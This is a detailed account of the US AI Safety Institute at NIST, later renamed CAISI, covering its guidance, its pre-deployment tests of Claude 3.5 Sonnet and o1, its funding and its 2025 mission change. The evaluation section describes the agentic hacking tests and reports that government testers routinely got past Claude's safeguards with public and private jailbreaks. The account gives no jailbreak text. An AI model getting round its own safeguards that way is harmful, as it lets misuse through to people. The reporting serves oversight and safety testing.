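In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources in reporting that NIST employees had threatened to resign over it. One source said that NIST had rushed the hiring, and the order had reportedly come from Raimondo. Employees reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's distant future. Critics of both say they distract from present harms such as bias. Christiano was also known for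 putting the chance that AI development ends in "doom" at 50%, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

Raimondo, by contrast, described the new leaders as the best in their fields, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said they would help establish the measurement science behind safe AI. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons risks that the executive order required. But Kaushik also sympathized with the scientists, saying that NIST's research had always been methodical and well grounded and that nobody had yet established a program to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

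The evidence for the resignation threats is weak. VentureBeat named no employee who had made one, and the article Slashdot quoted called the story controversial. A disagreement over method is more plausible, since the new institute had to look for dangers that might not have harmed anyone yet. But the tests it published that year were fairly conventional. The institute used hacking competitions and biology questions, and reported margins of error.

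### The consortium

NIST had called for members of an AI Safety Institute Consortium on November 2, 2023, the day after the institute was announced. The consortium was to help develop tools for measuring and improving the safety and trustworthiness of AI. NIST had drawn on outside help in much the same way for the AI RMF and in its 2023 working group on generative AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help the institute in early 2024, according to Fortune (2025), but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. This gave NIST advice from most of the large American developers. It doesn't seem to have included early access to their models, because the institute later negotiated separate agreements for that.

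### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile is the clearest example of work the institute inherited. The executive order had called for a companion to the AI RMF, and Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) published it on July 26, 2024. Its authors included Tabassi and Reva Schwartz, who had led NIST's report on bias. The profile's formal title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with a subtitle about generative AI, and it lists NIST's long-established Information Technology Laboratory as its contact, not the institute.

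The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST linked each risk to some of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table shortens the names of these characteristics.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe, explainable |
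| Confabulation | Confident false statements | Valid, safe, explainable, fair |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement or encouragement of self-harm | Safe, secure |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | Safe, secure, accountable, private |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of energy and other resources | Safe, accountable |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, or outputs that are too alike | Valid, fair |
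| Human-AI configuration | People rely on a system too much or too little, or become attached to it | All except secure |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Valid, safe, accountable, explainable |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems | Valid, safe, secure, private |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets | Accountable, private, fair |
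| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children or of adults who didn't consent | Safe, private, fair |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from suppliers | All seven |

"Safe" applies to ten of the twelve risks, so it does little to distinguish them. The characteristics fit weapons risks worst because they mostly describe a good product. If a chatbot will help someone make a virus more dangerous, valid and reliable answers increase the harm, so NIST sensibly left "valid and reliable" out of the CBRN row.

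The profile then suggests 212 actions, arranged under the framework's four functions. About 30 of them carry the CBRN label. A company developing a powerful chatbot might use them as follows:

- *Govern*: before development starts, it plans how to test for CBRN capabilities. It also sets minimum thresholds for approving a release and prepares a plan for halting the project.
- *Map*: it lists foreseeable illegal uses that would exceed its risk tolerance, and sets a policy on dangerous information in its training data.
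- *Measure*: it checks how the chatbot handles requests for help with weapons and whether users can get around its safeguards.
- *Manage*: it removes dangerous material from the training data where appropriate and monitors the chatbot after release. If the model performs outside the company's limits, the company retrains or withdraws it.

This partly fixed a weakness in the AI RMF, where the sentence about stopping in the face of catastrophic risk matched none of the 72 outcomes. A company that works through the profile will at least read the advice to have a plan for stopping. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, and NIST supplied no test for whether the chatbot had crossed them.

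NIST also limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. It cited research finding that language models had given people planning biological attacks little more help than a search engine. That rule is defensible for a measurement agency, but it works less well for frontier models, because the purpose of testing them is to find a dangerous capability before anyone has used it.

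### Draft guidance on misuse

The institute released its own first guidance on the same day as the profile. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) was one of five products the Commerce Department announced on the executive order's 270-day deadline, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). MeriTalk reported that the 27-page draft describes seven approaches to keeping people from deliberately using a model to cause harm, with advice on carrying them out and being transparent about it.

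The misuse draft is narrower than the profile. It addresses the developers of the most powerful models, while the profile is for anyone who develops or uses generative AI, such as a hospital or a bank. It also goes beyond NIST's classification of attacks by covering harmful uses of a model that works as intended.

Some commenters thought NIST had separated misuse risk too sharply from its older work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that misuse of generative AI was an extension of familiar AI risks and didn't need its own objectives. EPIC (2024) also wanted strong incentives and accountability so that developers would follow the advice. The software industry group SIIA objected that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well, and asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever the institute had no technical guidance for it.

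SIIA's point is harder for a measurement agency to answer, because advice to keep a risk below some level is of little use if developers can't tell what the level is. EPIC's point is less convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, since a bank that checks its loan model for discrimination learns nothing about whether a chatbot can help design a pathogen.

The guidance was still a draft at the end of 2024. The institute later released a second version and accepted comments on it until March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version seems to have followed.

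### Access to unreleased models

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their release. The institute would also do joint research with each company on evaluating models and reducing their risks.

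The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the institute's most important step in 2024, because without them it would have had nothing to test before release. But Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. Either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without breaking a law.

Companies had reasons to sign anyway. California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). A developer facing such rules could cite federal testing as evidence that it was already behaving responsibly. It's hard to know how much this mattered, especially for Anthropic, which had asked Congress to fund such testing more than a year earlier.

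### Partners in Washington and abroad

In November 2024, the institute set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to combine NIST's testing with the expertise of agencies that deal with weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. The institute had similar help with its test of OpenAI's o1, published a month later. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assisted with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with the biological ones.

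The institute also worked with its counterparts in other countries. Raimondo launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Commerce and State Departments arranged its first meeting in San Francisco, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. NIST had long experience with international standards committees, but this network was for government bodies that wanted to test models together.

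Its first joint exercise was a modest one, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks in October and November 2024. The benchmarks covered mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. NIST explained that the members knew some of them were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. Their experts met every week to coordinate. This was a sensible first step for a measurement body, because laboratories can't compare results if they run the same test differently.

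### How the two institutes tested Claude and o1

The American and British institutes published their joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and their joint evaluation of o1 on December 18. Both evaluations covered cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. The Claude evaluation also covered *safeguards*, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they compared the results with those of similar models already on the market.

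In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. For a hacking challenge, the procedure went like this:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, such as finding a secret string of text on another computer, and a list of the tools it could use.
2. The model proposed an action, for example a command to run.
3. The software ran the command in an isolated environment and added the result to the record.
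4. The model received the updated record and proposed its next action, until it found the string or ran out of steps.

In its o1 evaluation, the American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once. This scoring rule makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

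The table shows the main numbers from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Apprentice" tasks are meant to require the skill of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine learning test, 0% means the agent didn't improve the model it was given, and 100% means it matched the best human improvement.

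| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model (November) | o1 | Best other model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, for example, o1 led by ten points, but the standard error was about eight points for each model. o1 also solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, which is better evidence of a real lead.

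Claude's results show how unstable such scores can be. It scored 36% on the British apprentice tasks in November, but 46% a month later, when it was the comparison for o1. The first figure came from a version that Anthropic hadn't yet released, which may explain some of the change. But the o1 evaluation had only 13 tasks at this level, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could make a large difference.

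For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, both models did worse than human experts on most of it. With software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, Claude beat the experts on questions about such sequences, and o1 nearly matched them. Testing the models alone would therefore have underestimated what users could do with them. When the institute removed the answer choices from some of the questions, o1 and most of the other models did worse, in o1's case often because its answer was off by one. The British institute didn't publish its biological findings.

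The tests of Claude's safeguards gave the clearest result. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British institute, which also used jailbreaks of its own, found it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that their results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and that developers may have further protections against misuse.

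### The limits of the tests

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on Claude that readers should not treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow set of skills during a limited period of access. Users would probably find better ways of getting results from the model and more thorough ways around its safeguards. The institutes had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person, so a determined attacker with more money might achieve more.

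The early version of o1 that OpenAI provided for the evaluation also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but a better version of the model might have scored higher. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged that the British team couldn't say how capable o1 might be at its best. The American team was still unsure what the biology scores meant for real-world danger.

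These reports were unusually candid, but the companies alone decided whether to release the models. The institutes shared their findings with each developer before release, then published the Claude results four weeks after release and the o1 results thirteen days after. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the testing took place. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

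The scores no longer reflect what the best models can do. When OpenAI released o1, it ranked first of the 86 models tracked by the research group Epoch AI, but by mid-2026 it ranked 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, o1 scored 31%, and the best model since then has scored 99%. Models also improved quickly at hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the renamed UK AI Security Institute, puts their average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. A correct finding that a model can't do something dangerous may therefore be out of date within a year.

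### What NIST's measurement practice could and couldn't supply

The two evaluations clearly reflect NIST's older practices. The testers gave competing models the same tasks, reported their uncertainty and described their methods in enough detail for others to criticize them. They also refused to base a verdict on a score, as NIST had refused to do with face recognition.

The American institute's published tests of Claude and o1, however, did not follow one of NIST's best practices, keeping the test material secret. They relied on public challenges, questions and jailbreaks, which a model might have seen in training. The British institute had 32 private hacking tasks, written partly to avoid this problem. The American institute was new and had little time, so it had good reason to start with public material, but NIST knew the drawback better than most agencies.

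NIST's earlier practice could not solve the institute's problem of getting access to models. Unlike the face recognition rankings, the institute's results did little to help companies sell their products, because the institute told readers not to use its comparisons to choose between models. It therefore depended on the goodwill of two companies and had to work in the time they allowed.

Secure computing was another gap. Frontier models, unlike TrojAI detectors, are far too large and valuable for most developers to hand over, and the institute seems to have accessed them through the companies' own online services. That was enough for public biology questions, but a realistic test of weapons knowledge may involve questions and answers that the government must keep secret, which requires computers approved to handle them. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories had such computers, while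 NIST's AI program had never needed them for this purpose.

The institute also needed people who could tell whether an answer was dangerous. It had some cyber specialists of its own, and visiting specialists read records of o1's attempts at cyber challenges and judged how realistic the challenges were. Biology was harder to assess. The institute concluded that multiple-choice questions could reveal large gaps in a model's knowledge, but that once a model matched the experts, someone would have to watch people attempt real laboratory work with its help. That kind of study requires biologists, volunteers, a laboratory and probably months of access to the model.

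## Money, buildings and staff, 2023 to 2026

The institute has had very little money for biologists, private test questions and secure computers. Congress gave it $10 million a year for three years. Many of NIST's laboratories were in poor repair, and the agency had stopped filling vacancies. NIST relied on outsiders for part of its AI work, which led to a dispute with Congress within weeks of the institute's announcement.

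### What Congress paid

The table gives the main sums in millions of dollars. A federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. *Earmarks* are sums that Congress assigns to particular projects. NIST's earmarks are mostly for universities and other outside bodies, so NIST can't spend that money on its own work.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
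| NIST: requested | – | – | just under 1,500 | 831.9 | 853.9 |
| NIST: appropriated | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | undecided |
| NIST: appropriated, without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | undecided |
| AI: authorized by the 2020 Act | 77.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 | none | none |
| AI: requested | – | – | 50.0 | – | 73.0 |
| AI: appropriated | – | – | no increase | 55–56 | undecided |
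| Institute: requested | – | – | 40.1 | – | 28.0 |
| Institute: appropriated | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | undecided |
| Institute: Technology Modernization Fund | – | – | probably 4.3 | about 5 | – |

The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), and those for 2026 come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

NIST's total funding fell by just over 10% in 2024. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the cut "devastating", according to Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024). But more than half of the reduction was in earmarks. Funding for NIST's own programs fell by about 6%, with $33 million less for the laboratories and $42 million less for maintenance. The 2026 total is the highest of the four years, but it includes $663 million of earmarks, and the laboratories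 received slightly less than in 2025.

The institute received its first $10 million in the same year as the cut. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for that sum in February 2024, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

For 2025, the Biden administration requested $50 million for AI, an increase of $41.7 million, according to NIST's written answers to the House science committee (NIST, 2024). The institute would have received $40.1 million, partly to turn its pilot tests of unreleased models into "a reliable apparatus". Supporters gave a different figure for the increase, $47.7 million. Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* reports that more than 90 groups backed the request, including OpenAI, the data company Palantir and the American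 Civil Liberties Union. Senate appropriators agreed to fund it in full, but Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution without the increase, which kept NIST's own programs at the previous year's level.

For 2026, the Trump administration requested $831.9 million for all of NIST (NIST, 2025), and Congress provided more than twice that. Congress's total included $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for the institute, according to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. Most of NIST's AI money therefore goes to work outside the institute. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 positions for AI.

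The institute also has money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced $10 million for the institute in July 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes this as a loan split across two years, which brings the institute's 2026 budget to about $15 million. Because the loan is temporary, it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" in fiscal year 2025, which is probably the first part of the loan.

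### The state of the laboratories

In its spending law for 2021, Congress had asked for an independent study of NIST's buildings. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63% of NIST's research facilities and 69% of its other facilities failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition.

A committee of twelve experts held ten meetings, questioned NIST's staff and toured both main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, which together have 91 buildings. The committee asked to see spaces in good condition as well as bad. It also spoke to three other government agencies and a university laboratory about how they manage their buildings.

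The committee endorsed NIST's draft plan for repairing the damage, which called for two sums every year for at least twelve years:

- $300 million to $400 million for new buildings and major renovations
- $120 million to $150 million for maintenance and repairs

In 2023, NIST had $130 million for maintenance and nothing for construction on its own campuses, according to *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023).

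Power outages at NIST destroyed an electron microscope worth $6 million, and a water leak destroyed another worth $2.5 million. Locascio, NIST's director, said in February 2023 that she had been "camping out in different places" since November because the main administrative building was essentially closed.

The study has limits. NIST commissioned it, and the committee reviewed NIST's cost estimates only "at a high level". The National Academies say the committee had no time to rank the repairs and chose not to examine alternatives to NIST's plan. The study's best-known estimate, that bad facilities cost researchers 10% to 40% of their productivity, comes from what staff reported. But physical damage such as destroyed microscopes is hard to exaggerate, and NIST's outside advisers had been warning Congress about the buildings for twenty years.

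A Washington Post article in March 2024 connected NIST's decaying laboratories to the agency's responsibility for AI safety. Robusto cites the article in arguing that underfunding had hurt NIST's AI work and could force the agency to choose between its employees' safety and its research. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin, 2024) also mentions black mold and leaking roofs.

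The poor condition of NIST's buildings probably affects chatbot testing less than physical measurements such as weighing a kilogram, because the chatbots run on other organizations' computers. It still affects AI work indirectly, because it makes recruiting harder and repairs use money that could go to research. The facilities office had also taken over NIST's computer infrastructure, which had a large maintenance backlog of its own.

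Maintenance funding has since improved. Vanek (March 2026) reported in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* that the year's $128 million for maintenance met the committee's target, but that NIST had received nothing for construction and major renovations since 2018. Vanek put the most important overdue repairs at $678 million. NIST had estimated its whole backlog at over $1.1 billion in 2023, but Vanek's figure covers only a first group of projects, so it doesn't show that the backlog has shrunk.

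### The hiring freeze

Locascio told the House science committee in May 2024 that the year's cuts had forced NIST to "stop hiring and filling gaps", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that NIST had also reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers.

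The freeze evidently had exceptions, because the institute had added five leaders a month earlier. Locascio said NIST was spending $6 million on the institute and would meet all the deadlines in Executive Order 14110. But she said it would be "very, very tough" to continue writing guidelines and evaluating models without more money.

Other programs bore part of the cost. Congress passed the 2024 budget so late in the fiscal year that NIST had to take the savings from money it hadn't yet committed, such as grants, contracts and travel. It ended its support for a university center on forensic science a year early. NIST also moved money to its database of software vulnerabilities, which had fallen badly behind, partly by cutting travel to some in-person meetings of standards bodies. The travel cut saved little and was awkward for NIST, which had urged the rest of the government to engage consistently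 with those bodies.

The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties would distract it from its core programs. His concern was reasonable, because the executive order had given NIST about a dozen AI tasks without any money to pay for them.

Staff numbers fell further after the change of government. By May 2025, NIST had lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, according to Szakal. That was roughly an eighth of the 3,500 federal employees it had at the time of the buildings study.

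### Help from companies, universities and donors

NIST had so few staff that it needed outside help. The institute's consortium grew to nearly 300 organizations, which gave NIST far more expertise than it could have hired. It also meant that companies with a stake in the guidelines were helping to develop them. The institute relied on its research agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to unreleased models.

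NIST also funded outside research, awarding $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for an AI research center (NIST, 2024). Locascio had said NIST was spending the same amount on the AI Safety Institute.

Langevin, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an independent foundation that could raise money for NIST and help it attract talented people. Several agencies already had one. The foundation for the National Institutes of Health had raised $1.2 billion since it began, and the one for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention $1.6 billion. A much smaller sum would have transformed the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, members of both parties introduced bills to create a foundation for NIST.

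A foundation's likeliest donors include AI companies and people who have grown rich from them, but the institute tests those companies' products. The foundation could refuse their money or keep donors out of decisions about testing, but either rule would probably reduce what it raised. NIST already depends on developers for access, so it would be unwise to depend on them for salaries as well.

### The planned RAND award

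The dispute over outside research began on December 14, 2023, six weeks after the institute was announced. A bipartisan group from the House science committee, including Lucas and Lofgren, sent a letter asking how the institute would fund and oversee research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

The letter didn't name the organizations NIST planned to support. Two people familiar with the plans said one was RAND, a think tank that does a lot of research for the government, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). In a footnote, the legislators cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review.

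NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process for the research. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick accused the committee of misrepresentation, according to technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a reworded copy of the original news report.

RAND had also advised the White House on Executive Order 14110. A letter to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), claims that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially the section on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson had described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly hostile and calls NIST's safety standards "woke", so its account should be read with some caution. But even by RAND's account, NIST was considering paying an organization that had helped shape the order. That was a good reason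 to hold an open competition, although it doesn't show that RAND would have done the work badly.

### The gap with Britain

By mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American institute, according to Transformer. The UK institute had worked with NIST on the 2024 tests of Claude and o1.

Transformer doesn't give the calculation behind this comparison. If it used its own figure of $15 million for the American institute, the British budget would be just under $90 million a year. If it counted only the $10 million from Congress, the British budget would be just under $60 million. The Trump administration has asked for $28 million for its institute in 2027, which would be less than half the British budget in either case.

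According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The difference in funding is probably part of the reason, but the White House had also sidelined the American institute that year.

### What more money could buy

NIST's 2027 request would add 34 AI positions for $16.1 million, or about $470,000 each. At that rate, $10 million a year supports about 21 people, who would have to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models and guidance for companies. Recruiting them is also difficult. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House science committee that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*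 (2026).

Secure computing is more expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged institute with its own high-security computers. It estimates that this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to put the institute into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. These are advocates' estimates, but even the lowest annual figure, $67 million, is more than four times the institute's 2026 budget.

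Extra staff and computers would also speed up testing by letting the institute run more evaluations at once, but it would still have no power to make developers hand over their models earlier.

The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, so its record suggests how much a well-funded institute can do with voluntary access. Money may improve that access somewhat, since developers have more reason to cooperate with testers who find flaws their own staff missed.

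## The change of government and the renamed institute in 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had expanded NIST's AI work by assigning it about a dozen tasks and had given its advice some authority. Trump kept the AI Safety Institute, but in June his commerce secretary renamed it and changed part of its mission.

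### What fell and what stayed

The rescission ended the order's instructions to other agencies to use the AI RMF and NIST's red-teaming guidance. NIST's guidelines remained available because they were voluntary and didn't depend on the order, but companies had less reason to follow them.

Three days later, Trump signed a second order calling for an AI action plan and a review of anything agencies had done under the old order that might conflict with the new policy. According to NIST, the accompanying fact sheet cited the agency's plan for AI standards, probably the one Trump had ordered in 2019. The new administration could therefore treat part of NIST's AI program as its own.

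The duties Congress gave NIST in 2020 and 2022 stayed in force because a president can't repeal a law. NIST still had to support standards for trustworthy AI, methods of testing for bias, and testbeds.

The institute had weaker protection because no law had created it. But the rescinded order hadn't created it either, so rescinding the order didn't close it. Its agreements with developers didn't depend on the order. Slides from March 2026 list frontier labs among the institute's partners (NIST, 2026). The agreements waive the companies' terms of service so that the institute's testers may try to jailbreak the models. The TRAINS taskforce and the consortium were also still running.

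### Departures and reported layoffs

In December 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was already leaving for a nonprofit, Bloomberg Government reported. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025.

Later that month, reports emerged of a plan to dismiss about 500 probationary NIST employees, with significant cuts at the institute. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe explained that such a cut would hit AI work especially hard. The government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts on catastrophic risks were recent hires from the private sector.

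The plan doesn't seem to have gone ahead in full. According to Szakal's budget update, NIST had lost about 420 employees by May, including those who left voluntarily, so fewer than 500 probationary employees had lost their jobs by then. The total doesn't show how many of the 420 worked at the institute, where even a few departures would have mattered. Enough staff remained for the institute to publish a large evaluation of Chinese models in September.

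### A new name and a partly new mission

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the mission the US Department of Commerce announced in November 2023 with the one in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
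| Overall role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models | Serve as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Provide environments in which researchers can evaluate new risks and address known ones | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" national security risks |
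| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Foreign AI | No task | Assess adversaries' models, including for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Support the department's tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Develop and run evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Work with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure US "dominance" of AI standards |

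The department replaced the word "safety" with "security" in the institute's tasks. The newer text is more concrete about testing, though, since the department told the institute to make agreements with developers and lead the evaluations itself, as it had already started doing in 2024.

NIST had already left "speculative risks" out of its Generative AI Profile under President Biden, so the focus on demonstrable risks is a smaller change than it seems. The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It didn't mention models that escape human control through deception, one of the three dangers in the rescinded order, but its examples don't rule out other risks.

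The clause on other countries changed the most. The Biden administration had wanted the institute to have foreign partners, and the Trump administration also wanted it to argue against foreign regulations. Joint work still continued. NIST lists a later exercise with the British institute and a publication from the international network, which now has "measurement" in its name instead of "safety".

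Lutnick's explanation was that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of an office that had published draft advice and test results and couldn't limit anybody. He may have been criticizing Biden's AI policy as a whole.

Carvao (2025) called the statement's language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and not to let them limit innovators. In July, Carvao (2025) described the new name as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the announcement as continuing the institute's core mission, with bipartisan support. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025)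 took a middle position, reporting that the institute would focus more on commercial AI's potential while still evaluating safety. MacKenzie seems right that the daily work of testing continued, though the government's purpose for the tests seems to have changed as Carvao described.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released its action plan on July 23, 2025. By NIST's count, it contains more than 90 recommended actions and names the agency in more than 25. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the institute a role in these tasks, among others:

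- evaluating Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points
- publishing guidance so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations
- holding meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods
- working with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack
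- writing security standards for AI data centers
- helping developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders
- sharing warnings about AI security threats and preparing for AI incidents

NIST also lists national security evaluations of frontier models among the plan's tasks.

The plan begins with a call to cut red tape, but it also recommends that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This could give NIST's methods some force in regulation. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's focus on standards and said that the interpretability research the plan proposes would probably help security.

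### The instruction to revise the framework

In a passage on free speech, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It wanted the AI the government buys to reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". When NIST launched the framework in January 2023, the deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had hoped it would advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all".

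The instruction mainly affects one of the seven characteristics, "fair, with harmful bias managed". The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) says that responsible AI should be "equitable" and names sustainability as a core concept. In the Core, Govern 3 says organizations should prioritize diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce, and Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The definition of "safe" also mentions the environment, but that is broader than climate change, so NIST could keep it. The other five characteristics could probably stay almost unchanged.

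Removing fairness altogether would be harder, because Congress requires NIST to define that term, along with bias. NIST could delete a lot of language without losing the measurements. A company that uses face matching to unlock a door would still need to know how often the system wrongly rejects employees in each group, whatever NIST calls the problem.

The White House named only the framework, so it is less clear what should happen to the Generative AI Profile, which lists misleading content and environmental impacts among its twelve risks.

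More than a year after the instruction, NIST was still working on the revision. In March 2026, it listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead", and its resource center still describes it as "in progress". Version 1.0 remains available from NIST. In April 2026, the agency began a new profile for AI in critical infrastructure, based on the framework, and described it in a *Concept Note*.

NIST had asked for public comments before it wrote version 1.0, whereas this time the White House chose the subjects to delete first.

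### The DeepSeek evaluation

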